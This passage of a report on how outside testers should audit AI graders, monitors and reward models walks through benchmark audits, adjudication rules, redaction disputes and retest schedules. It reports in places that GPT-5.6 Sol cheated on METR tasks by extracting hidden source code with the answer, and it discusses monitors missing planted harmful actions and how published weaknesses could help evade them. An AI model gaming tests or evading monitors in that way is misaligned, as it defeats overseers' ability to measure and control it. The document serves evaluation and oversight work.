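Very small samples of expert labels also can't establish whether a judging component was wrong. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 labels before its software reports statistics on a judge, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that its formulas became unreliable below 20.

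### OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath answers

The people who know an answer key best may also have a stake in the score. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

Epoch said in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and their solutions. Epoch was preparing another 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold. It said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and accepted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician personally believed OpenAI's score but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own evaluation.

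When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The gap between that score and OpenAI's higher December score doesn't show that OpenAI misused the answers. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI may have used more computing power or better supporting software, and that the two tests used different versions of the problem set. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

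Comparing scores on the withheld problems with scores on the others would be a fairer test, though a weak one. If a model's true score is 25%, chance alone can move its result on 50 problems by about 12 points either way, so the comparison would detect only a large advantage.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI's access changed the finding, but the access damaged the finding's credibility because outsiders can't verify a verbal promise. Epoch could have avoided much of this damage by disclosing the funding at the start and keeping more of the solutions to itself.

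### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

In 2026 OpenAI decided whether the graders of two coding benchmarks were wrong, although both benchmarks had been used to score its own models. It also had a reputation to protect, because it had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, using engineers to pick 500 sound tasks from a larger set.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, mostly tests that rejected correct repairs.

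The choice of tasks shaped this finding, because tests that wrongly reject good work tend to turn up among tasks a model fails. Tests that wrongly pass bad work tend to turn up among tasks it appears to solve. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, so it looked mainly where corrections would make models seem more capable. The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

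The same report includes a finding unfavorable to OpenAI. Its GPT-5.2 could reproduce the reference repair for at least one task, which suggests that the answer was in the model's training data. Models from Anthropic and Google showed similar signs. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI's AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. OpenAI published both figures and estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

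The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and so let incomplete repairs pass. Engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. These faults inflate models' scores, and the review that relied on OpenAI's own model found fewer than half as many of them. OpenAI attributes the gap to the agents' generally cautious labeling, which is plausible because they found fewer broken tasks overall. The other 445 tasks got no such review, so any faults the filter missed in them remain.

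An outsider's audit of the whole benchmark, described on the page of *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's 30% also includes tasks whose tests check too little, which doesn't make a task unsolvable. Without the 9.4% that the engineers put in that category, their figure falls from 34.1% to 24.7%, close to the top of the outsider's range. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because it found that some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

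OpenAI's conflict of interest seems to have affected the newer audit's credibility more than its finding. The two effects are harder to separate in the earlier audit, because auditing only the failures could produce a one-sided result even if every engineer judged each task fairly.

### Why testers shouldn't rule on their own results

If the owner doesn't make the decision, it shouldn't automatically pass to the testers, because they have a conflict of interest too. Owners gain from denying failures, while testers gain from finding them, since a striking failure brings publicity and more work. Fixed pay removes one motive, but testers still want to have found something.

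Under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, the person or committee that makes the certification decision must not have taken part in the evaluation. It also requires that appeals be decided or approved by people who weren't involved in the disputed certification work. These people can work for the same certification body, so the rule keeps people from judging appeals against their own work but doesn't protect against a bias that the whole organization shares.

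Medicine provides better evidence on how much an assessor's knowledge matters. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared assessors who knew which treatment each patient had received with assessors in the same trials who did not. Across 21 trials, the assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect on the odds of a bad outcome by 36% on average, so a treatment that made no difference according to the blinded assessors would seem to cut those odds by about a third. In a 2013 review of outcomes measured on scales, Hróbjartsson and colleagues found an average exaggeration of 68%, with a plausible range of 14% to 230%.

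These trials mostly concerned outcomes that call for judgment. Moustgaard and colleagues (2020) compared blinded trials with separate unblinded ones and found no average difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The reviews by Hróbjartsson and colleagues have the advantage of comparing blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial. Deciding whether an agent's action was harmful also calls for judgment, so it seems wise to blind the adjudicator when this is easy.

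### How one ruling moved METR's result

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had to decide whether runs like this counted as successes.

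| Ruling on the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behavior is the same in each row. All three rulings have sensible arguments behind them. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, which supports counting the run as a failure. But it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried, which supports discarding the run. Someone worried about what the model can achieve by any means might count the run as a success.

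The estimate is so sensitive to rulings on a handful of runs partly because the test contains few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

It is unclear which ruling would benefit OpenAI. A longer horizon makes the model more attractive to customers, but also brings it closer to the level at which OpenAI's own rules require stronger safeguards. METR both tested the model and made the ruling, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says it had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions as a result. METR reduced the problem by applying its usual rule and also publishing the results under the alternatives, for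 readers who disagree with its ruling.

### A procedure for rulings

The procedure below suits components whose verdicts outsiders rely on. It assumes that the adjudicators don't work for the owner or the tester.

1. Before testing, the owner and the tester write down what counts as a failure, with examples of borderline cases. They also decide how to treat cheating, refusals and broken tasks. The adjudicators approve the text, and nobody changes it after the first result arrives.
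2. The tester saves every output and the judge's full record for it. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends keeping such logs and checking model judges against people on a representative sample.
3. Someone outside both teams mixes disputed cases with undisputed ones and removes the component's verdicts, the names of the models and any note of who submitted each case.
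4. At least two adjudicators rule on each case separately. They record their reasons before they discuss it, and a third settles any disagreement.
5. The published result gives the number of disagreements and shows how the headline figure changes if all the disputed cases go one way or the other.
6. Either side may appeal within a fixed time, perhaps ten working days, by naming the criterion that the adjudicators misapplied. People who took no part in the test or the original ruling decide the appeal.

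The mixture of cases in step 3 prevents the one-sided review in the invented monitor test, where engineers reexamined only the 40 misses out of 200 planted actions. Suppose the adjudicators instead see all 40 misses, 40 of the 160 catches drawn at random, and 20 harmless actions. They decide that 10 of the misses and 2 of the 40 catches weren't harmful. At that rate, 8 of the 160 catches would be mislabeled, which leaves 152 catches and 30 misses. The monitor's sensitivity rises from 80% to 84%, and the owner gets credit for the fact that mislabeled actions really were more common among the misses.

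The harmless actions measure the adjudicators' own mistakes. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar check for evaluators, modeled on forensic laboratories, where staff receive test cases as part of their routine work and don't know which cases are tests.

Step 5 needs more than a raw rate of agreement. If two adjudicators each call 90% of cases harmful, they will agree on 82% of cases by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Actual agreement of 88% is then only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. In that case, the criteria are probably too vague, and the headline figure is less trustworthy.

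Appeals can bring back the bias that blinding removed, because an owner will appeal only findings of failure and usually has more staff to prepare appeals than a small evaluator has to answer them. For every case an owner appeals, the panel could also reopen a randomly chosen case that went in the owner's favor. Kalkar and colleagues would also keep unresolved disputes visible in the record. Appeals also need someone with a duty to answer them. The outsider who audited SWE-Bench Pro reported its faults to the project and got no reply.

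If three adjudicators spend 20 minutes on each of the 100 cases in the monitor example, the work takes 100 hours before any appeal. An organizer can save much of this time by using a program to settle cases with a clear answer, such as a wrong sum, and by sampling the rest. The third adjudicator can also read only the cases on which the first two disagree.

Blinding can also hide facts that matter. An adjudicator who sees an agent delete a folder may call it harmful without knowing that the user had asked for a cleanup an hour earlier. The agent's instructions and the relevant history should therefore stay in the file, even if they reveal which company built the model. If some information would reveal the monitor's verdict, the adjudicators can rule without it, rule again after seeing it, and record both rulings. OpenAI's engineers worked similarly on SWE-Bench Pro, forming their own view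 of each task before they used the automated analysis. If many rulings change, either the context was essential or the monitor's verdict swayed the adjudicators, and their written reasons should help show which.

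## Reporting what was tested, left out and withheld

A published account that covers only what the testers attacked can mislead outsiders, even when adjudicators rule fairly on every disputed case. Suppose an outside group reports that it tested three of a developer's judging components and found serious weaknesses in two. Readers will probably assume that the testers picked the most important components, or at least typical ones. If the developer kept two others out of the test while negotiating its scope, that assumption could be wrong even though every sentence in the account is true.

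When a tester and a system's owner negotiate what to test, a subject may be missing from the report because the tester asked to include it and the owner refused. Readers tend to assume that the author left it out because it didn't matter. The owner may have had a good reason to refuse, but readers can't ask about it if they don't know about the refusal.

A list of tests also encourages people to stretch the findings. Kalkar and colleagues propose limiting each finding to the version, uses and conditions named in a verification record. The record would also list what the review excluded and how each exclusion limits the conclusion. Under that rule, a company couldn't use a good result for one monitor on coding work to claim that its monitoring works.

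### What an adequate report contains

Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, covering the scope, the findings and evidence, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer hasn't yet addressed. A test of judging components needs some more specific entries:

| Entry | What the testers should record | What readers can't judge without it |
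|---|---|---|
| Components and versions | Underlying model, instructions, threshold and traffic | Whether the result applies to the component in use today |
| Selection | Who or what chose each component | Whether the tested components resemble the others |
| Exclusions | Every component the owner left out, with its reason | How much of the system the result leaves open |
| Refused requests | What the testers asked for, the reason for refusal and any alternative | Whether missing evidence could change the result |
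| Conflicts | Money, equipment, past jobs and other ties | How far to trust close judgments |
| Adjudication | The rules, who applied them and how many cases they disputed | Whether another reasonable ruling would change the result |
| Redactions | What kind of material is missing and which conclusions rest on it | Which findings they have to take on trust |
| Staff interviews | Whom the testers asked to meet, whom they met and who else was present | Whether staff could speak freely |

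A report with all this could run to a hundred pages, and few people would read it, so the testers should put a one-page scope statement at the front. It should begin by stating the decision the test was meant to inform, since a gap in testing that is harmless for one decision can be serious for another.

### "Could not be assessed" as a result

Testers need a third verdict besides pass and fail, such as "insufficient evidence" or "could not be assessed", for cases where evidence is missing. This verdict differs from "not tested", which means that nobody attempted the test.

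Apollo Research has published a result of this general kind in *Scheming research*, its list of past assessments, which has two entries for February 5, 2026. For OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, Apollo reported stronger abilities to sabotage AI research than in earlier models. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it wrote that it had "declined to provide any formal assessment". Entries like the second keep readers from taking the lack of a reported result to mean that testing found no problems.

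Testers can also misuse this verdict by writing "could not be assessed" when the available evidence already looks bad, because they don't want to offend the developer. To prevent this, testers should name the missing evidence and report what they did find. If they planted 40 harmful actions before losing access and the monitor missed 30 of them, they should report the 30 misses even if 40 cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate.

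### The dispute over publication in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. But in October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

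Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish, while it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

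These replies resolve only part of the dispute. Anthropic confirmed that it wants approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI's position depends on what counts as confidential, and Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A developer that defines "confidential" broadly enough can use a right to redact much like a right to approve.

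Developers can also influence a report without using any formal right. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack. The two nonprofits also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They say that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stand by the findings. But they acknowledge that their worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Stricter contract terms wouldn't have removed that worry, and readers know about it only because the evaluators disclosed it.

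### What Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI

Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI puts some of the limits on publication in writing. Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether subversion is detectable. According to the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also promised not to conceal data from Apollo merely because it could make the company look bad.

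Apollo Research is allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. In its announcement, Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. If an evaluator had no such right, a developer could remove evidence without readers knowing it had existed.

The ban on redacting a finding because it is unfavorable will be hard to enforce, because it depends on OpenAI's motive. Most unfavorable findings about an internal monitor rest on confidential material, so OpenAI would usually also have a permitted reason to redact them. A stronger term would require the company to name the harm that publishing each redacted passage would cause.

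Apollo also can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. There is a fair case for this rule, because an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts, and a formal attestation makes the company answerable for the statement.

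Suppose an engineer tells the assessors that a team loosened a grader's threshold shortly before a release. If the record of changes is outside the agreed access and OpenAI declines to attest to the change, the assessors can report that a gap exists but not what the engineer told them. OpenAI, the company being assessed, would then have decided whether the public learned of the change.

According to thezvi, Transluce won't be able to publicly share results about internal-only models, so its published findings may leave out some of the models it examines.

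### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Rules about employees' statements matter only if employees are willing to talk. On October 8, 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang published a letter about their dismissal from OpenAI the week before. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak and Balesni both say that OpenAI cited their contact with outside evaluators as the reason for firing them. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says the company told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He calls OpenAI's stated reasons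 a pretext. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak writes that he believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Wang, however, says that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT staff to remove it.

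OpenAI disputes that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It says that an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, that all three broke the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It hasn't published the details. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

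Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI hasn't released its evidence and the former employees are describing conversations that left no written record. Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far. In November OpenAI signed an agreement with METR, though its scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

The dispute affects what testers can learn even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees decide what to say according to what they think might happen to them. Documents describe how a monitor should work, but the engineer who maintains it knows which alerts staff ignore and which team switched it off last month. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they had before. If so, testers at OpenAI may get every document they request but not learn from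 staff which others to request.

The letter asked for well-defined internal procedures for working with outside experts, and OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations. With a written list of what staff may tell testers, employees could speak without guessing what is allowed, and the company could still discipline someone who clearly went beyond the list.

### The case for redaction and the case for disclosure

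One good reason for developers to withhold parts of a report is to keep trade secrets from rivals. Technology companies commonly bar outside firms from sharing such information without consent, so this restriction isn't unique to AI.

The second reason for withholding details is that people trying to get past a monitor could misuse them, as could an AI agent that can read the web. A description of the monitor's weaknesses might also enter the training data of a later model that the same monitor has to watch. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency but would withhold sensitive details such as datasets on biological weapons and insights into breaking a model's safeguards, according to the summary of its position in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

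To judge a risk, readers may need information that the developer considers a trade secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such cases lead to arguments and redactions. Customers and regulators can't check a finding whose evidence is missing, and a system's owner may feel less pressure to fix a fault that nobody else knows about.

Both sides can get much of what they want if testers separate results from methods. Readers can use a result such as "The monitor missed 30% of attempts to delete its logs" to judge how much to rely on the monitor, without seeing the transcripts that would show them how to repeat those attempts. Even that result would help an attacker decide where to look, so the testers might publish an overall rate immediately and withhold the breakdown until the owner has fixed the weakness.

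### Tiered reports

A tiered report gives different readers different amounts of detail:

| Reader | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Scope statement, overall results, severity of each finding, exclusions and the effect of redactions | On publication |
| Regulator, oversight board and a second evaluator | All of the above, plus the kinds of failure and the disputed cases | On publication, in confidence |
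| Testers and authorized staff on site | Full transcripts, instructions and code | During the test |
| The public, in a supplement | The kinds of failure, without working examples | After the repair, or after a fixed period such as 90 days |

Without the fixed period, an owner could keep a weakness secret by never repairing it. If publishing would still be dangerous when the period ends, the oversight board could extend the period and disclose the extension.

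Tiers also make it easy to move every embarrassing finding into the confidential version. Two rules would limit this. The public version would always state that a finding exists and how severe it is, and someone who works for neither the developer nor the testers would read the fuller version and sign a statement that the public one isn't misleading. Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the evaluator, who would also say whether any redaction is material to the conclusions.

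At the lowest level of disclosure, a developer says publicly only that a review took place. This can be worse than publishing nothing, because the developer gains credibility from a review whose results nobody outside can see.

### A scope statement for the hypothetical developer

Suppose the developer with eight judging components has completed three outside tests. Before testing began, the owner excluded its two reward models, so the organizer drew the second test from the five components that remained after the first. The scope statement might read as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

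Purpose: to help customers and regulators decide how far to rely on the developer's safety report and its claims about internal agents.

| Component | How it entered or left the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation grader, version 6 | Highest risk score | Flagged 240 of 300 harmful answers from the flagship, or 80% (75% to 84%) |
| Monitor of internal agents, version 11 | Weighted lottery among five components | Flagged 360 of 400 planted actions in four kinds of traffic, or 90% (87% to 93%); fifth kind could not be assessed |
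| Training-environment screen, version 3 | Owner changed its threshold, which met a written trigger | Flagged 70 of 100 tasks that reward cheating, or 70% (60% to 78%) |
| Harmlessness reward model | Owner excluded it to protect training methods; validator rejected the reason | Could not be assessed |
| Helpfulness reward model | Owner excluded it because a replacement arrives in three weeks; validator agreed | Not tested |
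| Unit-test grader for code | In scope, not selected | Not tested |
| Capability benchmark grader | In scope, not selected | Not tested |
| Product safety classifier | In scope, not selected | Not tested |

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Refused request | Transcripts of agents that work on model training. The owner offered a summary, which the validator found inadequate. |
| Conflicts | The developer supplied $50,000 in computing credits, an amount fixed before the test. One tester left the developer 14 months ago and did not work on the components under test. |
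| Rulings | Two outside adjudicators ruled without seeing the components' verdicts. The owner disputed 10 of the monitor's 40 misses and lost every dispute. If it had won them all, the catch rate would be 92%. |
| Redactions | The text of the 40 actions the monitor missed. Readers can't check that these were harmful, but a second evaluator read them on site and agreed. |
| Staff interviews | The testers asked to meet 12 employees and met 9, six of them with a manager present. |
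| Open finding | The owner has adjusted the screen's threshold again. Nobody outside has tested the repair. |

Readers may conclude that this version of the safety evaluation grader misses about a fifth of the flagship's harmful answers of the kinds tested. They can use that figure to correct the failure rate in the developer's safety report. If the reported rate is 4.0% and false alarms are negligible, the true rate is about 5% (4.0 / 0.80), with a range of 4.8% to 5.3% based on the interval for the grader's sensitivity.

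The monitor's 90% figure applies only to the kinds of actions the testers planted, in the four kinds of traffic they could reach. It can't support a claim about agents that work on model training, which may be the agents a regulator worries about most.

Weak results in two of the three tests also don't show that two-thirds of the developer's components are weak. The organizer chose the grader for its risk and the screen because it had recently changed. Only the monitor was chosen by lottery, and a result from one of five components is weak evidence about the other four.

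The helpfulness reward model was left out of testing because it is about to be retired. The validator accepted that reason, so the exclusion is little evidence about the model's quality. The owner kept the harmlessness reward model closed to testing even after the validator rejected the reason given. That doesn't prove the model has a fault, but a careful customer would give no weight to claims that depend on it.

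### Escalating unresolved findings

Some findings are too urgent to hold until publication. The screen in the example lets through 30% of the tasks that reward cheating. If a new flagship model is training on those tasks, a quarterly report may come out after training has ended.

Charnock and colleagues describe a series of people and bodies to whom testers can take such a finding. With deadlines added, the procedure could run like this:

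1. The testers send the finding to a senior employee whom the developer has made formally accountable for safety. That person replies in writing within five working days.
2. If the finding is serious or the reply doesn't resolve it, the testers take it to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. That body has ten working days.
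3. If a particularly serious finding remains unresolved, the testers notify an appropriate government body.
4. The developer publishes which recommendations it will adopt and how, and then reports on its progress.

If a danger is immediate, testers should be able to start the first two steps on the same day. Because the accountable employee and the board both have a stake in keeping the developer's work on schedule, much of the pressure on them to act comes from the third step, reporting to the authority. That step will work only if the contract lets testers share confidential information with the authority. Testers also need protection from retaliation. Evaluators asked for this in a September 2026 public letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed.

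Going to the government also has drawbacks. An agency without technical staff may not understand the finding, and a developer that expects testers to report it to the government may show them less. Testers can limit both problems by going to the government only with serious findings that the board has failed to resolve.

### When to test again

A result applies to the version that the testers attacked, and developers change their components often. Kalkar and colleagues would require a fresh review when an updated model replaces the one under evaluation or when the technology around it changes substantially. For judging components, the agreement should name the changes in advance:

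| Change | Smallest adequate retest |
|---|---|
| New base model in a grader, reward model or monitor | Full outside test, because the old error rates describe a different model |
| New model for the component to judge | Fresh measurement of sensitivity and specificity on that model's outputs |
| New instructions or threshold | Rerun of the saved cases, including harmless ones |
| New kind of traffic | Check that the monitor runs on it, then planted failures within it |
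| Repair of a reported fault | The failed cases, plus variants the owner hasn't seen |
| Component starts supplying training rewards | Full outside test and a new risk score |
| Serious incident | Targeted investigation of every component that should have caught it |

A team may adjust a monitor several times a month, so outsiders can't fully test it after every small change. The owner can rerun saved cases automatically after each change, as long as an outsider keeps some of them hidden, and call in outside testers for larger changes. The agreement should also make test results expire, perhaps after six months, even for components that appear unchanged.

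Retests should compare individual cases as well as totals. Suppose the developer gives the monitor a new base model, and testers rerun the same 400 planted actions. The new version might again catch 360, but catch 25 that the old one missed and miss 25 that the old one caught. The catch rate is still 90%, but 25 of the 40 misses are new, and any extra checks that staff built around the old weaknesses may not cover them.
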